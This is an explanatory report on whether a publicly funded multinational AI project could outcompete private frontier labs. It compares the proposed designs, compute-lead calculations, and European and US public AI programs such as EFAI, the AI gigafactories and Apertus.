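# Could a public joint AI project outcompete the private frontier labs?

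## What is a public joint project, and why ask whether it could compete?

A public joint AI project is an organization that several governments fund and oversee, and that trains its own frontier models, which are AI systems among the most capable available. As of October 2026, private companies make the leading frontier models. Since at least 2023, universities and think tanks have proposed that governments build these models together. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, included the idea in her political guidelines. She wanted Europe to pool its AI resources as countries do for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva.

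Supporters want a public joint project partly because training has become too expensive for universities and most countries. Many also think governments, rather than shareholders, should control a technology that affects everybody. Safety is another motive. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies with similar capabilities have little room to slow down over a safety problem, whereas a project far ahead of the rest could take as long as it needed. On this view, the project needs a lead, meaning the time a rival would take to reach the leader's current capability.

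### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, images and computer code and has the model predict pieces of it. After each attempt, a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. According to *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, progress had by then come to depend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

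Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP, the total number of operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Developers use AI accelerators, chips designed for such arithmetic, and install tens of thousands of them close together because the chips constantly exchange results during training. Few firms can supply these chips. American companies such as Nvidia design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

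The chips also need electricity. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. He estimated that its data center would hold tens of millions of chips and draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

Skilled staff choose the training data and design the training process, testing ideas in smaller experiments first. Those experiments also need chips, so a shortage limits research as well as the final run. In 2024 Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million. That figure covers only the share of the chips' working life that the run uses; the computing cluster itself cost about ten times as much. He expected single runs to cost $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held.

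After training a model, the company runs it to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Inference uses the same kinds of chips as training. Customers pay by subscription or by use, and their payments help finance the next model.

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) listed the makers of the most popular systems in 2024 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American-owned. All five are still training large new models in 2026, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek trail them. Such companies are the private frontier labs. Some own their data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic grew using computing power from Microsoft and Amazon, two of the hyperscalers, which are companies that run very large data centers and rent out capacity.

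### Four designs for a public project

The oldest of the four designs is also the most exclusive. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Any country could join, perhaps with the United States and China as sponsors. Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above a threshold (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP), and would later restrict the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Training GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times that much computation, so the ban would have covered models well below the frontier at the time.

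Inside the facility, researchers would start from models roughly as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose behavior they could bound in advance. They would expand capability only after proving the previous step safe, and would stop building if they could not. The first products would be scientific, such as medical discoveries, and all members would share them. Private firms could keep building narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget, and they explicitly set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the ban.

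The European "CERN for AI" of Juijn and colleagues has a budget and no ban. Its sponsor, the Brussels think tank now named the Centre for Future Generations, asks for €30–35 billion over three years. The itemized version comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each with two AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical plant | €6.5 billion |
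| Networking between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Maintenance and other operations | €1 billion |

The money would come from the European Union, the member countries and private partners. In its later blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations lists the first members as the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips to make the project competitive with the leading companies by 2026. Even so, this was a modest form of parity, since they also report that Google had ordered at least 400,000 of the same chips, as well as millions of its own design.

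They write that the EU "shouldn't try to beat American AI players at the current AI development paradigm", because those companies have more experience, years of unpublished methods and better infrastructure. The institution would instead run three to ten research programs on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, in the hope that one of them changes the field. It could still train large models of the usual kind, partly for income and partly for practice. Private companies would help pay for the work and turn the results into products. If the research failed, the institution could rent out its chips.

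Belfield's version is a partnership between the companies, the United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. It is the last of four institutions in his paper, after domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and a treaty on advanced chips. The countries would share the cost. East Asia and the Netherlands would contribute chipmaking, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would contribute cheap power. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. Belfield sets no budget, but he expects chips, clusters and power plants to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions.

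The partnership would begin with a pilot. Governments would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it reached the market, since companies would already have ordered the current one. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model with companies as contractors, and pay for a larger round only if the pilot went well. At this stage, Belfield writes, the project "would not seek to compete with these companies, but to partner with them".

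In Belfield's fourth phase, the project would absorb the remaining private efforts if it prospered, but without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips preferentially to the project for a set period, and eventually perhaps exclusively. Once the project had moved on to the next generation, it could sell or transfer its used chips to licensed companies and public agencies in the member countries. Companies there that stayed outside the project could still train their own models, but on older hardware and below frontier scale. Belfield ranks this design above both purely private and purely national development for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

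The newest of the four is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished paper, and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, a satellite organization that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which initially gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes, and private companies competed for the contracts to develop the technology.

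In MacAskill's version, the founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the chip supply chain. The United States would provide 52 percent of the capital and hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, or deciding what values to train into it, would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, with every founding government having shutdown switches.

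Under this plan, the project would hire one or more private labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project, though the detailed terms limit the ban to frontier models "for AI R&D". A non-member that also stopped such training would get cheap access to the models and a share of the equity, while one that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

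MacAskill gives no total budget, but he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. He doubts that politicians would readily put $1 trillion into one project, let alone $10 trillion. To outspend the labs tenfold, a public project therefore has to start before the sum required becomes too large to fund.

### What "CERN for AI" can mean

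At CERN, member states jointly pay for accelerators that none of them would build alone, and physicists from many countries use them. People have applied the comparison to institutions that have little else in common. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complain that earlier proposals under the name focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. A project of that sort supplies shared computing by buying chips and dividing them among researchers who would otherwise have none, and it takes no customers from private labs.

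Juijn and colleagues mean something larger, a counterweight to the companies that pursues research the companies neglect. One unit of their institution would analyze the risks of other developers' models and report them to governments, much as Britain's AI Safety Institute did when they wrote. A body with only that task would depend on the labs' cooperation and would have no reason to outdo them.

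Brundage uses the term in two of these senses. In one, a global scientific community pools resources to run shared infrastructure openly for civilian purposes. In the other, companies and countries merge their efforts into a project that "over time would become the leading player in developing advanced AI capabilities". He would start with secure chips and data centers, add joint safety research, and only then pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build more capable models. He reasons that because no frontier company holds close to a majority of the relevant computing power, a merged project could train substantially more capable systems than any of them.

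A public joint project would compete with the private labs only if it built frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed institution to be able one day to advance the most capable systems in the world, "even if it doesn't do so from day one". But much of the support for a "CERN for AI" is for shared computing or safety research, and governments could provide both without taking any business from OpenAI.

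### Why the ban raises the question

None of the four designs involves a public project beating the labs in open competition. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying. Belfield would enlist the companies and later divert the best chips away from any that refused to join, which would take state power even without a legal ban on their frontier training. The two designs that make the strongest claims for the project, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, include a law or treaty that reserves frontier training for the public project or forbids others to do it.

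By its designers' own reasoning, MAGIC would lose to its competitors without the mandated ban. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safety work slows a developer down and that a competitive market favors the unsafe system. They add that the bounded designs they have in mind could not keep up with conventional models running on more computing power.

MacAskill's case is less clear. He wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, and says that it could be "de facto or de jure". His plan includes oversized training runs to put the project decisively ahead and a ban to stop anyone else from trying, but leaves open whether the runs would be enough without the ban. If they were, private labs would give up frontier training because it would no longer be profitable, and governments would not need a ban that every country with a frontier lab would have to pass and enforce.

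## What would count as outcompeting the private labs?

A public project would outcompete the private labs most completely if it drove them all out of frontier training, but most of the goals people have for such a project don't require that.

| Outcome | What the project would have achieved | Purpose that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful public alternative | Its models do most of what people want from AI, though private ones are better | Public access |
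| Parity | Its best model is about as capable as the best private one | Bargaining power |
| Lead of a stated length | The nearest rival would need, say, six months to match its current model | Room to slow down once |
| Lasting lead | It keeps that lead through successive generations of models | Room to slow down repeatedly |
| Displacement | Private labs have stopped training frontier models | Monopoly |

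Public access is the least demanding standard. A school system or health ministry that wants a model under public control can use one some months behind the best, as long as the model handles the tasks required and stays available.

It is harder to say whether gaining bargaining power would count as outcompeting the labs. In his Forethought note, MacAskill lists ways for other democracies to press the United States into sharing control of AI. One is to threaten to build their own program, an "Airbus for AGI". He suspects that such threats might not need to be very credible, since his plan asks the United States to concede little. Against a private lab, though, the threat would be to stop buying. Governments would lose very little by carrying it out if their own model matched the lab's, but they would lose more the further behind it was.

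Slowing down uses up a lead. Suppose a project is eight months ahead and stops for six months to fix a safety problem. It resumes with a two-month lead and has to rebuild it before it can safely stop for as long again. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause "for a few months at a time" could be hugely valuable, which suggests more than one pause.

He also wants the project to be able to ban particularly dangerous uses of AI. A lead over the private labs would only delay those uses, because a lab one year behind could offer them a year later. To prevent them, the project would have to displace the private labs, or a law would have to prohibit those uses.

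### How long leads last now

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score per model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

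The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover among companies. Epoch counts models, so a lab that replaces its own leading model is counted again. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI led without a break for 194 days from September 2024, and again for about seven months from April 2025. Globaia counts 12 changes between labs in an undated dashboard built on Epoch's data. Some of the margins are also tiny. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but another edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

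A lab can stay at the top for a long time with only a short lead over its nearest rival. During OpenAI's seven months at the top, xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of o3 after 12 weeks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after about 15. On this evidence, the leading lab has recently been about three months ahead of its nearest competitor.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further back. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the older leader. The gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points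 a year.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading labs do not always release their best models.

Governments can already run a model perhaps four to seven months behind the frontier without training their own. A public project that aims only to provide a useful alternative has to improve on such models, for example through better support for small languages or a guarantee that nobody will withdraw the model.

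### How much lead a larger training run buys

The lead the project would gain from MacAskill's threefold or tenfold training runs depends on how fast private runs are growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six.

Let the project's run be *k* times the largest private run, and let private runs grow by a factor of *g* each year. Private labs reach the project's size after *t* years, when *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *k*:

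*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

At fivefold annual growth, a run three times larger has a lead of about 8 months (ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years), and a run ten times larger has a lead of about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years). Across Epoch's range for the growth rate, the leads are 7 to 10 months and 15 to 20 months, respectively.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, independently calculated that pooling American computing power in one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. They expected this to move scaling forward by about a year, which is close to the 10 to 12 months the formula gives.

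A lead of 8 months would be long by current standards, and one of 17 months would be extraordinary. But the calculation assumes that rivals do not respond and that capability follows compute.

Rivals could respond with larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, so these labs can expand faster than total supply. They can also move chips to training from other work. If they doubled their largest run in response to the project, a threefold computing advantage would fall to 1.5 times and the project's lead to 3 months. A tenfold advantage would fall to five times and the lead to 12 months.

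Private training runs also keep growing while the project builds its cluster, so its compute advantage has to last until training finishes. Larger clusters take longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it, though it considers a smaller effect plausible. Suppose governments order a cluster ten times the size of their rivals', it takes a year longer to finish, and private runs grow fivefold in that year. The project would then have twice as much compute as its rivals and a five-month lead. If rivals also doubled their runs on top of that growth, the lead would disappear.

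At the frontier, capability has mostly followed compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad knowledge test. It separates the effect of training compute from the effects of release date, developer and factors specific to each model. Compute explained 80–90 percent of the performance of the best models.

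The rule is much less reliable for any one model. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, a prominent example, took about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which by the formula should have given it a 15-month lead. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored about three points higher. Both compute estimates are speculative and the scores' confidence intervals overlap, but Grok 4 plainly did not have a 15-month lead. A public project that got only a third as much out of its chips as its rivals would need a training run three times larger to match them, and a newcomer may well start out less efficient.

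Methods also improve for everyone. Mertens and colleagues estimate that this shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 a year. A rival can therefore eventually match the project's current model with a smaller training run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within a third of a point of GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the compute by Epoch's estimates. If rivals' compute grows fivefold a year and each unit becomes 3.5 times as effective, their effective compute grows about 17-fold a year, and the leads shrink to under 5 and under 10 months.

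The table gives the resulting leads in months, rounded.

| Assumption | Run 3 times larger | Run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Private runs grow fivefold a year and nothing else changes | 8 | 17 |
| Rivals double their largest run, or the project is half as efficient | 3 | 12 |
| Rivals also benefit from shared better methods | 5 | 10 |
| Rivals double their run and benefit from better methods | 2 | 7 |
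| The larger cluster takes longer to build | 2 | 5 |
| Growth of private runs slows to 2.5-fold a year | 14 | 30 |

The last row shows the opposite case, slower growth, which is a real possibility. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of training runs. Labs have made up some of the difference by training for longer, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to stop making economic sense, and frontier models would reach that limit by about 2027. Slower growth would make any lead last longer. It would also make a run ten times larger harder to assemble, because it would need a bigger share of the world's chips.

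No single row is strong evidence, because one model's efficiency can vary by more than the project's whole advantage. The 17-month figure is best treated as close to an upper limit unless private growth slows.

### Keeping the lead

To stay ahead by the same margin, the project would have to outspend its rivals on every new model. Even then, users might stop noticing the difference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to extra compute diminish so much that even a company scaling exponentially faster than others would eventually have little advantage.

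A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They compare a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year with one whose compute grows by a smaller factor *a*. If both start with effective compute *C* and *P* measures performance, the gap after *t* years is *P*(*bᵗC*) − *P*(*aᵗC*). For any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap shrinks to zero because both developers approach the limit. For a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows very slowly, more slowly than log log *C*.

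Their example is two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. As ordinary models approach 100 percent accuracy, she has less reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can finish at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps gaining from larger models. A public project with a lasting lead would keep customers like him, but it would have little to offer the first engineer.

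### Why leading would not displace the labs

Anthropic had no model at the top of Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, but it remained one of the main private labs, and Epoch describes rapid growth in its revenue and funding over that period. The index is an average over many tasks, so a lab can trail overall and still be the best at what its customers need. A public project would displace such a lab only if customers left it or investors stopped funding it.

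A much larger training run may also not improve a model enough to make customers switch. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly would reach about 90 percent with ten times the compute, and 85 percent with three times. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from published scaling laws that halving the error rate would take about 90 times the compute, rather than ten. Customers would value either improvement, but many would still accept the weaker model at a lower price.

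The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market because the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent. The percentages mean little because the ECI, the index they come from, has an arbitrary zero point, but Anthropic's growth fits his conclusion.

Labs that are behind can also learn from the leader. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and sells it widely, and the others work out how to copy it. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Google has complained about the practice, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts for this purpose.

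A public project could protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but then the private labs would keep their customers. Publishing the weights would give the public the widest possible access, but every rival would also have the model the same day.

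## What have publicly funded AI projects built so far?

No group of governments has yet trained a frontier model. Switzerland has trained a much smaller model on its own, and European countries have bought many chips, but most of the money announced for the larger projects is still uncommitted.

Totals for European AI spending are hard to check. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) reports that the EU has no consistent method for labeling money spent on AI. How much detail is available also depends on whether the European Commission manages the money itself, shares the job with member countries, or works through bodies such as the European Investment Bank. A signed contract or a published tender is therefore better evidence than any European total.

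### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closest to a public joint project. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI*, a communiqué from the French president's office dated December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission started the initiative. They are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory.

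Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that the Élysée values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the pledge to AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Some of the pledge will be computing time and engineering help, and the partners have not published how much will be cash.

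The €800 million pledge comes to €160 million a year if spread evenly over five years. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €10.5 billion a year for their "CERN for AI", about 65 times as much. Even if the whole pledge were cash, the annual sum would pay 320 people at the average salary they assumed, with nothing left for chips.

The seven countries may add computing time from their public supercomputers. They are studying a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, a GPU-hour being one AI accelerator running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contribution equals

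100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year.

Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. That was more than 17 times as many, 21 months before EFAI's launch.

By a rough calculation, a full year of those hours would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training, or seven times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. This assumes each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a plausible rate for the Nvidia chips that most labs used in 2024. With frontier training runs growing fivefold a year, private labs would have reached that size about 14 months after GPT-4, in mid-2024. Chips three times as fast would move the date to early 2025. So even if EFAI put a whole year's computing into one model, it would start out about two years behind in scale.

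The laboratory plans to divide the hours among several projects, so each will have less to work with. Libnanews points out that the value of the hours depends on which machines the countries offer and whether researchers can use enough chips together. The founders have not named any sites or said how many hours each country will give.

EFAI will consist of a consortium and a laboratory. The countries are setting up the consortium to hold the computing capacity, and each will join it under its own national procedures. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers and pick the projects. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the director and the first research topics. The organizers plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, they have to appoint the leadership, create both legal entities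 and reserve the computing time.

EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and on learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Super Express describes this as going beyond today's large language models. These plans do not put EFAI in direct competition with the frontier labs. Juijn and colleagues proposed much the same bet on approaches the leading companies neglect.

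An earlier plan for a non-profit European laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative, was somewhat closer to the private labs' business. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, its priorities included agentic AI. These are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the private labs already sell them. The Centre for Future Generations liked the plan's non-profit structure because it would protect researchers from commercial pressure to "release or perish". The Centre also approved of handing over successful ventures once "private capital can take over".

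EFAI's founders likewise expect start-ups to form once results are usable, and Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) describes the initiative mainly as a way to produce a new generation of them. If it succeeds in this, OpenAI would have new private competitors. The founders also want open science, but they have not decided how to license the results or the models' weights, so it is unclear what outside companies could reuse.

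At the same Paris summit, companies made the more direct attempt to reach the frontier. The French lab Mistral AI and the chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for frontier models. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, roughly three times EFAI's announced resources.

### The AI gigafactories

The EU's largest public AI program pays for data centers. In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced four "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, for training very large models. Von der Leyen called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI". The Commission says an informal call then drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries.

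EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, issued the formal tender on July 30, 2026. By then, the planned number of gigafactories had risen to seven. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to build and run them.

Press reports differ on the size of the sites. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives at least 100,000 chips for every site, while *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) gives at least 75,000 for four sites and at least 100,000 for three. Open Future's figures fit the official rule better, because EuroHPC JU requires three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factories" have. The Council of the EU (2025) puts the largest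 of those at 25,000 chips, which implies 75,000 to 100,000 per site.

The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips in total, but separate consortia would run them. According to Agence Europe, the largest could open with 40,000 chips and reach 100,000 in a second phase. At full size, a large gigafactory would have half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, though they would be newer and faster.

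The program's headline cost is €30 billion. Stan gives the planned split between public and private funding, and Open Future reports how much of the public funding was firm as of July 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | About €1 billion | Committed |
| Member countries | About €1 billion | Expected to match the EU's commitment |
| Further public money | About €8 billion | EU share depends on the next long-term EU budget |
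| Private investors | About €20 billion | Depends on the winning bids |

The EU's firm commitment is thus about a thirtieth of the headline figure, and less than the EU funding on offer. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU over two phases, for a total of up to €2 billion.

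Governments will contribute by guaranteeing to buy computing time. France, for example, has promised to buy €100 million worth for its public administrations, including research and hospitals, from whichever project wins a site in France. Such a promise helps the builder borrow money, but the government gets only a share of the computing time, not an AI model.

Bids were originally due on November 12, 2026, according to Open Future, which expected awards in early 2027 and construction to start that year. On November 5, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the first of the tender's two lots to February 4, 2027, because member countries needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The second lot kept a deadline of December 3, 2026. No gigafactory is under construction yet, and the last bids are due about two years after the Commission announced the program.

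A finished gigafactory would compete with Amazon's or Microsoft's data centers more than with OpenAI. The tender lists researchers, public authorities, entrepreneurs and companies as the intended users. One of these users might train a frontier model there, but that user could just as well be a private lab. Europe would also still depend on American suppliers, since Stan expects the chips to come from the United States.

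### Computing for researchers

Europe has made more progress with smaller machines. It already has a network of 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centers with services for researchers and companies. Investment in the first seven totals €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU, according to EUbusiness.

One of the seven is in Kajaani, Finland. *AMD to power Europe's next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (Gibson, 2026) reports that EuroHPC JU has signed a contract with the manufacturer Bull for LUMI-AI, a new machine built on AMD chips. It will cost €387.8 million and should start running in 2027, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*. Unlike the gigafactories, LUMI-AI is a firm commitment, with a supplier, a site and a price. It is also AMD's second large European supercomputer order, so the company has a commercial reason to support EFAI.

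Britain's AI Research Resource similarly gives scientists and small companies time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running all year, it could supply about 48 million GPU-hours, nearly half of what EFAI's seven countries are considering together. In January 2025 the government set a goal of expanding the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. Users choose their own research, and the program has no frontier model of its own.

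The EU also funds a research network called RAISE, which coordinates scientists and data across Europe. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* puts RAISE's funding at €107 million. The network concentrates on using AI in science, so it is a "CERN for AI" in the narrow sense that Reddel and Pataki complained about.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to train models for research in fields such as fusion energy and biotechnology. It set no budget. A month earlier, the department had announced Solstice, a computer for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips, putting it on the scale of a large European gigafactory.

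OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organizations that signed agreements with the US Department of Energy in December 2025 to collaborate on the Genesis Mission. The government contributes data, laboratories and scientific problems, and the companies contribute models and engineers. If the project succeeded, it would probably make the frontier labs' products more useful to scientists.

### Apertus

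Apertus is the clearest example of public institutions training a large general-purpose model themselves. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released it in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, and published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. Few private developers disclose that much. About 40 percent of the data was in languages other than English, and the model covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German.

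The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a third of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

The developers compared Apertus, before its second stage of training, with other models at the same stage. The larger version of Apertus averaged 67.5 percent on six tests of common-sense reasoning and language understanding. The same-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 67.3 percent, and a slightly larger version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 69.8 percent. On these tests, a public team roughly matched private open-weight models of similar size.

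But both rivals were about a year old, and Meta had released a version of Llama 3.1 nearly six times larger than the one tested. The comparison included no model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out a month before Apertus. The tests also separate models poorly. The smaller Apertus, with 8 billion weights, averaged 65.8 percent, less than two points behind a version almost nine times its size. None of the six tests covered advanced mathematics or programming, where the frontier labs had concentrated much of their reinforcement learning.

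The Swiss institutions presented Apertus as a transparent model that researchers, companies and public agencies could inspect and adapt. It may be a better choice than a stronger private model for a hospital that must know what data its model was trained on, or for a broadcaster that needs Romansh. But a programmer looking for the most capable assistant in September 2025 had no reason to switch to it from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

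## Could governments match private spending?

A group of rich countries could afford to match any one frontier lab's research spending, but they would struggle to match the whole industry's spending on data centers. A public project looks hopeless when compared with the industry figure, which is mostly capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

### What private companies spend

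Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their forecasts over the year, and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same total. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Third-quarter spending |
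|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | About 640 | 720–740 | 210 |

The third-quarter total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports $207 billion for the same quarter. The figures differ because Fitzgerald also counts equipment that Amazon pays for through finance leases. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies delivered data-center capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply.

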